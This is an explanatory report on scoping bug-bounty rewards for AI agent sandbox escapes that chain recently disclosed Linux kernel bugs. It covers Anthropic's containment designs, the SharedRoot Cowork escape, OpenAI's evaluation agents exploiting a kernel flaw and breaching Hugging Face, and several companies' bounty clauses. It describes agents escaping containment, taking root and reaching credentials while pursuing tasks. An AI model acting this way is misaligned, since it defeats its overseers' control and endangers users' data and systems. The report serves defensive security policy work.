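# How AI developers should scope vulnerability rewards for agent containment failures

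## What a bounty program pays for, and how an agent's containment depends on other people's software

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for privately reporting security flaws in an organization's products, so that the organization can fix them before an attacker uses them. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and the large AI developers now run them too. Many of these developers' products are agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things such as run code, edit files or browse. Developers usually limit what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, which can be a set of process restrictions, a container or a virtual machine. A containment failure occurs when the agent, or code it runs, gets to files, networks or systems that the sandbox should have kept out of reach.

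Sandboxes depend largely on software that the AI developer uses but does not maintain, especially the kernel, the core of an operating system. A flaw in such software is called an upstream bug. When someone publishes one, many machines stay vulnerable for days or weeks, either because no fix exists yet (a zero-day) or because users have not installed an available fix (an n-day, named for the number of days the fix has been out). A researcher can combine a newly disclosed kernel bug with actions the agent is already allowed to take, and show the agent leaving its sandbox. Security researchers call such a combination an exploit chain and each weakness in it a link.

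People can reasonably disagree about whether a chain like that should earn a reward. The developer did not write the faulty code and may have had no time to replace it, but the researcher has shown that the product does not confine its agent.

### Bounties and disclosure programs

An organization can invite vulnerability reports without promising to pay for them. HackerOne, a company that hosts reporting programs, lists five parts of such a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP): a statement of purpose, a scope, a safe harbor, instructions for reporting, and an explanation of how the organization will evaluate reports. A bounty program adds payments, a price structure and targets for response times. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* distinguishes the two by whether the organization pays for each vulnerability, though an organization may occasionally reward someone through a VDP. US federal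 agencies must have a disclosure policy, but a bounty is optional, according to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, and an agency that wants one funds the payouts itself. A developer can therefore request and act on a class of reports even if it doesn't pay for them.

A bounty program's scope is what it pays for, and its exclusions are the published classes of report it does not pay for. Both can be defined by product or by kind of weakness. A framework from the US Department of Justice gives software bugs, poor password management, misconfigured systems and staff who fall for deception as examples of what an organization might include or exclude. In triage, staff check whether a submitted report is genuine and in scope, and how serious it is. Safe harbor is the developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the program's rules. It matters a good deal to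 researchers who test containment, because they try to break out of the company's sandbox.

A duplicate is a report of a flaw that the program already knows about, and usually only the first reporter earns the reward. Duplicates are a particular problem with upstream bugs, because once a kernel flaw is public, anyone can try it against every agent on the market. AI tools have made duplicates more common even before a flaw is public. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now requires people who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because such bugs keep reaching the kernel's security team from several researchers at once, often on the same day.

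### Three containment designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company confines its own agents. It begins with three sources of harm. A user may direct the agent to do damage, through malice or carelessness. The model may misbehave without anyone asking it to; Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. An outsider may also plant instructions in material the agent reads or attack the software that runs it.

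An outsider's attack can look to the model like an ordinary request from its user, as it did in an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with malicious instructions, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the attack.

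A sandbox escape that works for an obedient agent will generally also work for a misbehaving or hijacked one. A program should consider this when it reads a report, because the researcher normally demonstrates the escape by playing the user and telling the agent what to do. The program might otherwise object that users may do as they like with their own machines.

When users were asked to approve each action, they approved roughly 93% of the requests, so approval was a weak substitute for containment. Anthropic therefore relies on the environment an agent runs in to contain it, and has built three kinds.

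When Claude runs code for a user of the chat service claude.ai, it does so in a container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The container uses gVisor, an open-source layer between a program and the host's kernel. Anthropic also relies on seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that restricts what a program may ask the kernel to do. Both come from outside projects, but Anthropic built the parts around them, such as container orchestration and authentication between internal services. This sandbox protects Anthropic's infrastructure and protects customers from one another.

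Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. It confines the agent's shell commands with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, which Linux users install from their distribution (the organization, such as Ubuntu or Debian, that packages Linux for them). According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide, the operating system enforces the restrictions on files, while network traffic passes through a proxy that Anthropic supplies and that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy allows or blocks requests by hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic, a limit the guide acknowledges. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Anthropic's permission system, rather than the sandbox, controls the agent's built-in file tools. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's competing tool also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap,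 with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, as the fallback on older Linux systems.

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work, and Anthropic did not want its users to have to judge shell commands. Its local version runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine and separates it from the host, comes from Apple or Microsoft. The virtual machine contains a complete Linux system with its own kernel. *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026), which the agent itself generated in January 2026, identifies that system as Ubuntu 22.04. Anthropic did not write this kernel, but it chooses it and ships it in an image that the desktop application downloads. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent took full control inside the virtual machine, while the other four depend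 on the guest.

Anthropic first put the whole agent inside the virtual machine, then moved the agent's control loop out because any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes the resulting split, in which code runs in the virtual machine and an application-level permission system governs the agent's own file access on the host. Anthropic is now rolling out a combined chat and Cowork experience in which tasks run only on its servers, according to its *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A user's agent may therefore have moved from their own computer to Anthropic's servers between spring and winter.

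### How an upstream fix reaches an agent

The repair of Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine, is unusually well documented. Kernel developers committed the fix on 1 April 2026, according to OSTechNix, and the flaw became public on 29 April. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) records that Ubuntu released a stop-gap the same day that switched off the affected part of the kernel. Corrected kernels followed later. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, normally works in four-week kernel cycles with overlapping two-week security cycles, but its *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) announced that the next security cycle had started early, on 3 May. Users then had to install the new kernel. Ubuntu's automatic updates fetch a fix within 24 hours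 of its release, but the fix takes effect only after the machine restarts.

Distributions could in principle have used the four weeks between the fix and the disclosure. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, pointed out that his team had given Copy Fail a severity score, which it does for few flaws. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, replied on a security mailing list that the team had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday, 25 April, with results from 7.1 to 9.8, and that Copy Fail got 7.8. He seems right that no distribution could have picked it out by its score, though he accepted that the researchers who found the flaw had also chosen not to alert the distributions. The Linux kernel's own rules do not make it easy to alert them. Its documentation allows a finished fix for an undisclosed bug to wait up to 7 days, exceptionally 14, and advises reporters not to contact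 the distributions' private list until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

An AI developer stands further down this line, and how far down depends on the design.

| Stage | Hosted agent | Local agent, operating-system sandbox | Local agent, virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix written | Upstream maintainers | Upstream maintainers | Upstream maintainers |
| Bug made public | Finder or upstream maintainers | Finder or upstream maintainers | Finder or upstream maintainers |
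| Fix packaged | Distribution, or the developer building from source | Apple or the user's Linux distribution | Distribution for the guest kernel; Apple or Microsoft for the hypervisor |
| Product rebuilt | Developer | No such step: the product does not contain the component | Developer, for the guest system only |
| Fix installed | Developer | User | User, by accepting the developer's new image or the operating system's update |

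Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, calls the delay in the middle rows the "upstream patch gap", the period when an upstream supplier has a fix but the products that depend on it have not yet adopted it. The better-known "patch gap" is the time between a fix's release and its installation by users. Project Zero gives a supplier 90 days to fix a bug and, if the supplier meets that deadline, gives users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the details.

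For a hosted agent, the developer controls both the upstream patch gap and the final installation. For Claude Code on a laptop, Anthropic cannot install anything in the operating system, though it could warn the user or prevent Claude Code from running. Anthropic manages the virtual machines for Claude Code's cloud sessions, but customers who route sessions to their own infrastructure are responsible for isolation.

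A developer that cannot repair the kernel may still be able to shield its users from the flaw. Docker (2026), whose widely used container software runs on other people's kernels, had written none of the faulty code, but it changed its default restrictions so that containers could no longer reach the vulnerable part. Its first attempt broke networking for many older programs and had to be replaced. Docker wrote that for several days its engine was the only place where users could protect themselves without waiting for a new kernel. That overstates the case, since Ubuntu had a stop-gap on the day of disclosure, but Docker's change did protect users.

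### Whose code, and how recent

An exclusion for "recently disclosed bugs in third-party software" combines two separate tests, ownership (whose code is at fault) and recency (how long the bug has been public, and so whether anyone downstream has had a fair chance to respond).

Who owns the flawed code and how recently the flaw was published are separate questions. Suppose a kernel flaw has had a packaged fix for three months but is still present in the virtual machine image that an AI developer ships. The kernel's maintainers made and fixed the mistake, so the developer is responsible for the remaining delay. If a bounty program judged reports only by ownership, it would permanently exclude this one, even though only the developer can act on it. If the program judged only by recency, it would reject a report about the developer's own proxy because somebody had published the flaw last week.

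Ownership is also a matter of degree. Anthropic wrote its network proxies, ships local Cowork with a Linux kernel it did not write, and only uses Seatbelt, which Apple wrote and delivers. The Claude Cowork report of July 2026 involved the middle case, a Linux kernel bug that had been patched in mid-June, according to Techzine.

A recency rule needs a starting date, and Copy Fail has several possible ones. A thirty-day window starting from the kernel fix would have ended on 1 May, two days after the flaw was made public and before Canonical had begun its expedited kernel cycle. A window starting from disclosure would have ended on 29 May. If the window started when a distribution packaged the fix, the end date would differ for each distribution.

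### What failed in Anthropic's products

Anthropic reports that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the component that failed was one it built itself. In what it calls its most consequential incident, an outside researcher showed that files from a Cowork user's workspace could end up in an attacker's account. The files left through a network destination that Anthropic's custom proxy allowed because Cowork needs it to function. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Anthropic's own code was also at fault in three of the reports it received about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. The startup code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

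Developers have good reason to center a bounty's scope on their own components, because these are newer, fewer people have attacked them, and nobody else will fix them.

Anthropic's record of failures is a much weaker reason to leave upstream bugs out. The proxy followed its rule, and a mature proxy with the same rule would have let the same traffic through, so the incident is better evidence about Anthropic's policy than about whether old code is sturdier than new code. The record also includes only failures that Anthropic knew about and chose to describe. It depends partly on what researchers reported, and they have less reason to report upstream bugs if they don't expect to be paid for them. Long exposure to attackers also doesn't guarantee much about a particular component. Docker says Copy Fail affected kernels going back to about 2017, so it survived some nine years of the scrutiny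 that Anthropic credits for the strength of standard parts.

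## Public cases in which a recently disclosed bug defeated an agent's containment

Two public cases, both from July 2026, closely fit this description. Outside researchers got Anthropic's Claude Cowork to leave its virtual machine on a Mac, and OpenAI's own agents took control of a machine inside the company's research network. Each case relied partly on a Linux kernel bug that was already public. Only Cowork was a product a bounty hunter could have obtained and tested.

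### Claude Cowork and SharedRoot

Researchers at Accomplish AI published the Cowork escape on 23 July 2026 and named it SharedRoot. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session and, in the words of their principal security researcher Oren Yomtov, "sent one short message, and watched the agent escape the sandbox". The agent could then read and write files across the Mac without triggering a permission prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* lists cloud credentials and SSH keys, used to log in to other machines, among the files within reach. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had been running Cowork this way.

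The kernel bug was about five weeks old by then. The exact dates come from *SharedRoot Vulnerability Allows Claude Cowork AI to Escape Sandbox on macOS*, published by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, and are consistent with Techzine's report of a mid-June fix. *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, gives the status of Ubuntu's fixes two days before the write-up.

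| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the bug became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | The kernel bug becomes public; the upstream fix dates from about the same time | 0 |
| 17 June | Someone publishes the first working exploit for the bug | 1 |
| No date given | Accomplish AI reports the escape to Anthropic | Unknown |
| No date given | Anthropic closes the report as "informative" | Unknown |
| No date given | Anthropic releases a Cowork version that runs in the cloud by default | Unknown |
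| 21 July | Ubuntu still lists several kernel branches as vulnerable or in progress | 35 |
| 23 July | Accomplish AI publishes its write-up | 37 |

Without the report date, it is unclear whether a thirty-day grace period would have excluded Accomplish AI's report. Accomplish AI relied on a public bug and went to Anthropic before publishing, so the report almost certainly arrived within those 37 days. A thirty-day grace period starting on 16 June would have ended on 16 July, excluding a report sent on 10 July but admitting one sent on 20 July.

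### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic closed the report without issuing a direct fix, according to The Next Web, which cites the security news site The Hacker News. Bounty programs generally mark a report "informative" when it contains useful information but doesn't require a fix, and such reports usually receive no reward. Neither The Next Web nor SOCRadar mentions a payment or a rule that Anthropic cited. Their accounts therefore don't support attributing the decision to the 7-day or 30-day clauses on recently disclosed bugs in Anthropic's bounty rules.

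There are two other explanations, both second-hand. ThreatCluster writes that Anthropic treats the local sandbox as a convenience rather than a security boundary. If so, the age of the bug was irrelevant, because no escape from local Cowork would qualify. But the wording is the aggregator's own, and it is hard to reconcile with an article Anthropic published only two months earlier, which described Cowork's virtual machine as containment. The second explanation comes from SOCRadar, which describes the researchers' further recommendations as defense in depth, meaning added layers of protection rather than the repair of a fault. It is unclear from SOCRadar's sentence whether Anthropic or the researchers chose that phrase.

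On 20 March, the security company Armadin told Anthropic that it could run commands with full privileges inside Claude Cowork's sandbox on Windows, escape its isolation and remove the network restrictions. Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Armadin published its findings on 1 July.

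That reason doesn't fit SharedRoot well, because SharedRoot began with a message to the agent and the code ran inside the virtual machine, not on the Mac. Still, the Armadin reply shows that Anthropic has turned down a Cowork escape on grounds unrelated to the age of any bug, so a recency rule isn't needed to explain what happened to Accomplish AI's report. SharedRoot is therefore poor evidence of how recency exclusions work in practice, but much better evidence of what such an exclusion would cover.

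### Who owned each link

The kernel bug could not have exposed the Mac by itself. SOCRadar describes several conditions that all had to hold, and they divide by owner as follows:

- **Linux kernel project and Ubuntu:** the bug itself, and the packaging of its fix.
- **Anthropic:** the kernel version in the virtual machine image; the kernel features that the image left open to an ordinary session; a privileged helper program that shared files with the session; and a writable connection from the virtual machine to the Mac's file system, covering far more than the folder the user had chosen.

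SOCRadar considers the last of Anthropic's four the most consequential. If the connection had reached only one harmless directory, an agent with full control of the virtual machine would have gained little. Anthropic had meant only root, the guest system's account with full privileges, to use the connection. The safety of the user's files therefore depended on the guest's kernel having no bug that would let an ordinary user become root. That assumption was optimistic, because Copy Fail, a bug of exactly this kind, had become public seven weeks before the one in SharedRoot.

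The chain worked without a flaw in Apple's hypervisor because an agent could already reach the host's files from inside the guest.

Anthropic may not have had a patched kernel to ship. Ubuntu was still working on several branches on 21 July, and Cowork's guest system, which ran Ubuntu 22.04 in January, may have used one of them. A developer in that position can still change the guest's configuration or the way it shares files. All five controls that SOCRadar lists for users who cannot patch do one or the other, so none needs a new kernel. Docker's response to Copy Fail was similar. Such changes can break other things, and SOCRadar recommends one of the five only where it is compatible with how Cowork operates. Narrowing the file connection looks the least risky, since Cowork already asks the user which folder to connect.

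Press reports differed on what kind of bug this was. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls it a zero-day, although the kernel project had released a fix more than a month earlier. But users of any Ubuntu branch that still lacked a patched package on 21 July had no fix to install. A bounty rule that uses "zero-day" or "n-day" therefore has to specify whether the clock starts with the upstream project's fix or the distribution's.

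The severity scores have a similar problem. SOCRadar reports that the kernel project scored the bug 7.8 out of 10, the same as Copy Fail, while Ubuntu and Red Hat, another Linux distributor, both scored it 6.7. The scores differ because the scorers made different assumptions about what an attacker needs beforehand. All of them rate only the kernel bug and leave out the file connection, which determined how much a Cowork user could lose. A reward based on the bug's published score would therefore not reflect that potential loss.

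### What changed for users

After closing the report, Anthropic released a version of Cowork that runs tasks on Anthropic's servers by default. The researchers said the escape did not appear to apply there. Neither The Next Web nor SOCRadar establishes that the report prompted the change. Users who chose to run Cowork locally remained exposed unless they hardened their own setup, so TechRadar's description of the issue as partially mitigated seems fair.

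Few of those users were likely to do the hardening. Anthropic built Cowork for people who would rather not judge shell commands, yet they were advised to restrict file sharing and disable kernel features inside a virtual machine they may not have known existed. SOCRadar also recommends applying kernel fixes to that virtual machine, but Anthropic supplies the image, so most users had to wait for Anthropic to update it.

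The evidence for the danger is also limited. Accomplish AI demonstrated the escape on its own Mac, but did not identify which versions of Cowork were affected or establish whether the chain works on Windows. SOCRadar found no confirmed use by attackers. It also matters what the one short message asked for, because a demonstration in which the researcher directs the agent shows that the sandbox cannot hold it, but not how often an agent would try to leave.

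### OpenAI's agents on 19 July

OpenAI's incident shows agents trying to leave containment, though under unusual conditions. In July 2026, the company was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards that its released products have.

No recently disclosed kernel bug appears in OpenAI's account of the best-known part of the incident, the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in late August, agents reached the internet through zero-days in Artifactory, a JFrog software package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and apart from the Artifactory flaws they relied mainly on exposed credentials and on weaknesses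 in Hugging Face's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts 41 production servers on which the agents ran their own code.

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents identified a "recent, public" flaw in the Linux kernel of the machine they were running on. They retrieved an existing exploit, adapted it to that machine, gained full control and moved through the connected environment. OpenAI states that its agents' actions against its internal infrastructure were not part of the chain of events at Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. OpenAI included these actions in its account partly because they set off the alert that began its response. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* also treats the kernel event as unrelated to the Hugging Face hack.

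The kernel bug was again one of several steps. The agents escaped from a container that held Artifactory, which suggests that they had already left their assigned sandbox by some other means. OpenAI also describes a second evaluation run on the same day, in which agents from a different model regained administrator access using material left from the earlier intrusion. Axios reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI appears to describe access to its secrets management service as part of that second run, so the figure should not be used to measure the damage from the kernel bug.

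OpenAI gives no date for the bug's disclosure, and "recent" could mean two days or two months, so it is unknown how quickly the agents used the bug after it was disclosed. The case therefore cannot support any particular length of grace period. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a packaged fix was available on 19 July, so it is unclear whether the company was slow to patch or had nothing to install.

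OpenAI did have reason to expect attacks on its infrastructure. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. These warnings concerned a different product from the kernel, but a company that knows its agents are attacking the systems around them has more reason than most to install kernel fixes quickly or put another barrier beneath the container.

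OpenAI afterward required every workload in that environment to run in a micro virtual machine, which has its own kernel. A container shares the host's kernel, so one kernel bug can be enough to escape. A virtual machine removes that direct route, but SharedRoot shows how a developer can reopen it by giving the virtual machine access to too much of the host.

CISA added the kernel bug to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, 39 days after the agents used it. SecurityWeek found no other reports of anyone exploiting it and suggests that OpenAI's incident may be the reason for the listing. An AI developer's agents, running on the developer's own machines, therefore seem to have been the first publicly known to exploit the bug. CISA set a deadline of 30 August for installing the fix, compared with 10 September for an Artifactory flaw listed at the same time.

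### Why no outside researcher could have found it

No bounty could have produced a report about the event of 19 July, because it took place in a closed research environment that OpenAI does not offer to customers. Safeguards used in OpenAI's released products were disabled there. An outsider would have had to break into OpenAI to examine the sandbox. Outsiders also had no access to the model mainly responsible for the wider incident, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used.

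A company can invite reviewers into such an environment, but it decides what they examine. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, wrote a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their work does not cover the kernel event. Although OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, the public account of 19 July is essentially OpenAI's own. Developers need internal patching rules and invited testing for environments like this one, whatever their bounties cover.

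### When the agent uses the bug

In both cases the agent itself carried out the exploit. Developers should therefore reconsider the severity of bugs that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Such bugs normally seem less urgent than those that can be exploited over the internet, because an attacker must first find a way to run code on the machine. An agent that runs code can already do this. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also did the rest of an attacker's work, from noticing that the kernel was vulnerable to adapting someone else's exploit.

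The OpenAI event also shows that an agent can use a published kernel bug against its own containment without a malicious user, which weakens the objection that SharedRoot only shows users attacking their own computers. Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents against the company's infrastructure. The agents were trying to solve their assigned evaluation tasks, and the company described their actions as unintended. Because these were hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, the event is not good evidence of how ordinary products behave.

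Two incidents are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Containment failures in general are more common. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Next Web reports that researchers escaped the sandboxes of three other programming agents in the same month without breaking the sandboxes. The security firm Trail of Bits also ran a virtual-machine test in August 2026, but this was a planned experiment rather than an incident.

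The small number also reflects how cases become public. SharedRoot is known because its finders published it after Anthropic had closed their report. The 19 July event is known because OpenAI chose to describe it in its report on the Hugging Face breach. If a developer paid for a similar report and quietly fixed the problem, there might be no public trace. There might also be none if a researcher read an exclusion and decided not to test for such an escape.

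## What current bounty rules say about upstream and recently disclosed bugs

Many organizations' reporting rules contain a clause on recently disclosed bugs, though few of these clauses were probably written with AI agents in mind. Schiphol, the company that runs Amsterdam's airport, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Exceptions* that it does not want reports of new zero-days in commercial products if no patch exists or the patch is less than two weeks old. "We need time to patch our systems just like everyone else," it explains. *Out-of-Scope Bugs*, published by the bounty platform HackenProof, lists reports that programs typically refuse, including vulnerabilities disclosed less than 30 days ago and vulnerabilities in assets that the company running the program does not own.

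Schiphol counts its exclusion period from the patch, while HackenProof counts from the disclosure. The difference matters most when no patch exists, because Schiphol's exclusion then has no end date, while HackenProof's still ends after 30 days.

Schiphol's reasoning makes sense for an organization that runs its own servers, because its staff will hear about a famous bug from the news and many outside reports of it will only slow them down. It also applies to a hosted agent, but less well to a local one. The developer of a local agent may have no system of its own to patch, and it can't tell from news of a kernel bug whether a particular sandbox still contains the agent while users wait for the fix.

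### Anthropic's 7-day and 30-day clauses

Anthropic published its current bounty policy on 7 May 2026, and that version was still the latest in mid-June, around the time the kernel bug used in SharedRoot became public. The policy has two clauses on recently disclosed bugs. Under a program rule on "public zero-day vulnerabilities", Anthropic decides case by case whether to pay for a report if the bug's "official patch" came out within the past 7 days. The policy's list of findings excluded from rewards includes "widely publicized zero-day vulnerabilities" that have no patch or have had one for less than 30 days. The whole list is subject to Anthropic's discretion.

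For a widely publicized bug, the clauses apply as follows:

- **No patch yet:** only the 30-day clause applies, and it excludes the bug.
- **Patch less than 7 days old:** both apply, so Anthropic both excludes the bug and judges it case by case.
- **Patch 7 to 29 days old:** only the 30-day clause applies.
- **Patch 30 days old or more:** neither applies.

If the 7-day clause takes priority where the clauses overlap, a researcher has a better chance of payment on day 3 than on day 20. That would be backwards, and is probably unintended, because Anthropic has had more time to respond by day 20.

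The wording allows a more sensible reading, in which "public" and "widely publicized" mean different things. A kernel bug that appears only on a developers' mailing list is public, while Copy Fail, which had a name and press coverage, was widely publicized. Anthropic would then judge obscure bugs case by case for a week and exclude famous ones for a month, which makes some sense because famous bugs attract the most duplicate reports. But Anthropic doesn't define how much attention makes a bug "widely publicized", and an obscure bug can become famous while a researcher is still writing the report.

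The overlap can also be read as harmless, because Anthropic can make exceptions to its exclusions and so can pay for a report of any age. On this reading, the two clauses differ only in what a researcher should expect. The policy probably works this way in practice, but this gives a researcher little help in deciding whether a week of testing is worthwhile.

The overlap may have come about because Anthropic carried over a list of exclusions from an earlier, unpaid reporting program without reconciling it with the bounty's program rules. That program's first policy, from August 2024, had no recency clause. By 3 September 2024, Anthropic had added the 30-day exclusion in almost exactly its present words, with no 7-day rule beside it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic closed the unpaid program on 7 May 2026 and directed researchers to the bounty.

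The move did narrow the exclusion, because the unpaid program's policy left such bugs out altogether, whereas the bounty only withholds rewards for them. A researcher can now report a five-day-old kernel bug to Anthropic within the rules, but may not be paid for it.

### What counts as a zero-day, and as a patch

Both clauses use "zero-day" unusually, for bugs that already have a patch. Anthropic presumably means a bug that had no patch when it became public. If so, a researcher could fairly argue either way about whether Copy Fail counts, because the kernel project had fixed it before the disclosure but Ubuntu had not.

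The phrase "official patch" has the same weakness, because Anthropic doesn't specify whose patch counts. For a SharedRoot report sent on 20 July, the 30-day exclusion had ended if the kernel project's fix counted. It still applied if only a packaged fix from Ubuntu counted and Cowork's virtual machine used one of the unfinished branches.

Google's kernelCTF contest, which pays for working attacks on the Linux kernel, defines a zero-day more clearly. A bug qualifies only if the main kernel source has no fix for it and nobody has disclosed it in any form, including through an automated bug report. Any other bug counts as a 1-day, however old it is. Under this definition, Copy Fail would have stopped being a zero-day on 1 April.

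### Chains that include Anthropic's own flaw

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report "unless you need to chain vulnerabilities to demonstrate impact". Its policy does not settle how to treat a chain that combines a recently disclosed kernel bug with a mistake by Anthropic.

Both recency clauses exclude vulnerabilities, and neither mentions reports that use an excluded vulnerability as one step among several. Read literally, they exclude the kernel bug but leave Anthropic's own flaw eligible. The rule on chains supports this reading because it is meant to let researchers show how much damage a flaw can do, and it doesn't require every step to qualify separately.

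A stricter reader could reply that the damage depends on the excluded bug. Without the kernel bug, the rest of the SharedRoot chain does nothing on that day.

The researcher can't easily avoid the problem by reporting only Anthropic's part, because Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and closes theoretical reports. An overly broad file connection looks theoretical without the kernel bug needed to reach it. The literal reading is therefore better, because the stricter one would exclude Anthropic's own mistakes from the bounty whenever exposing them requires a recent bug.

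Even then, Anthropic has to agree that its part of the chain is a flaw. Its policy already treats some gaps as the user's responsibility. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software on the machine later runs one of those files, Anthropic does not consider that a vulnerability. It could take the same view of a file connection it designed deliberately.

Two other terms might apply to an upstream bug. Anthropic excludes "dependency hijacking", but this usually means tricking a product into loading an attacker's package in place of the real one, so it shouldn't apply to an accidental kernel bug. Anthropic also offers $100, at its discretion, for vulnerabilities that third parties fix in coordination with it. That seems to fit a new kernel bug that a researcher reports to Anthropic first, but it fits a published bug poorly, because the kernel developers already know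 about it and Anthropic has nothing to coordinate.

### GitHub and Microsoft

GitHub has separate rules for upstream bugs and recently disclosed ones. GitHub's undated *Ineligible submissions* excludes vulnerabilities in upstream dependencies and directs researchers to the maintainers. GitHub may make an exception if a vulnerability substantially affects its production systems and customer data, but the researcher must still report it to the maintainers first. A report that a GitHub service runs software with a known vulnerability becomes eligible 30 days after the vulnerability is publicly disclosed. The researcher must demonstrate actual harm, such as access to private data, and not just an old version number.

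These rules also appear to conflict, because a three-month-old kernel bug on a GitHub server is both a flaw in an upstream dependency and a case of known-vulnerable software. The upstream rule is probably meant to cover flaws that the maintainers still need to hear about, and the 30-day rule to cover GitHub's failure to install a fix. That would be a sensible division, and GitHub could make it clear by adding one sentence.

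GitHub's rules for individual products are a more useful model for agents because they define a boundary and reward crossing it. Dependabot, which updates the outside code that a project uses, runs untrusted code in a sandbox. Running code there is normal and earns nothing, but escaping to reach private network resources or another user's data is eligible. In Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environments, users have full privileges by design. Known flaws in preinstalled software don't qualify, but breaking the virtual machine's isolation does.

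None of the product rules depends on who wrote the faulty code. But the general rules apply to all of GitHub's products, so someone who escapes the Dependabot sandbox with a five-day-old kernel bug would probably still have to wait 25 days. GitHub also excludes vulnerabilities that require access to the local system, so a GitHub-style policy would suit hosted agents much better than agents on a user's laptop.

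Microsoft went further in December 2025 with a policy it called "In Scope by Default". It offered to pay for any critical vulnerability with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services, whether Microsoft, another company or an open-source project owned the code. Microsoft vice president Tom Gallagher explained that attackers "don't care who owns the code they try to exploit" (Arghire, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Program Expanded to Third-Party Code*). The policy took effect immediately and covers new online services from the day they launch. Microsoft also promised to create bounties for this kind of work where none existed.

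Under these launch terms, Microsoft pays for serious flaws in hosted services even when the flawed code belongs to someone else. The terms don't cover agents that run entirely on a user's machine. Arghire mentions no rule on recently disclosed bugs, so a kernel bug disclosed last week might not qualify.

Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, applies to the company's own open-source projects. It also covers third-party components if the researcher shows a qualifying effect on security. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that Microsoft or the wider security community already knows about typically earn nothing. Awards run from $300 to $15,000, and Microsoft may pay more at its discretion.

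Microsoft's open-source program excludes known bugs indefinitely, even if Microsoft has ignored them for a year, whereas GitHub's rule makes them eligible after a month. Microsoft's rule would be a poor one for the virtual machine images that agent developers ship and have to keep up to date.

In the same program, Microsoft generally excludes vulnerabilities limited to the local machine, but it makes exceptions for a few products, including the programming editor Visual Studio Code and Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. For Agent Framework, it rules out one type of attack that requires the attacker to control storage the framework trusts, because it regards that as a failure by whoever deployed the framework. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the user's operating system, though the argument would be weaker for a kernel that the developer ships itself.

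### OpenAI's and Google's AI programs

OpenAI divides its rewards between two public programs. It launched one of them, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March 2026 for harmful behavior that might not count as a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts reports of an attacker's text taking over a victim's agent and making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the behavior can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. Other harmful actions by an agent qualify if the report shows plausible and material harm.

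The 50% threshold is harder to meet for a chain than for a single weakness. If malicious text takes over the agent in 70% of attempts and a kernel exploit then works in 60%, the complete attack succeeds in only 42%, assuming the two are independent. Researchers who build containment chains would want to know whether OpenAI tests the takeover separately or only the final result, but the announcement doesn't make this clear.

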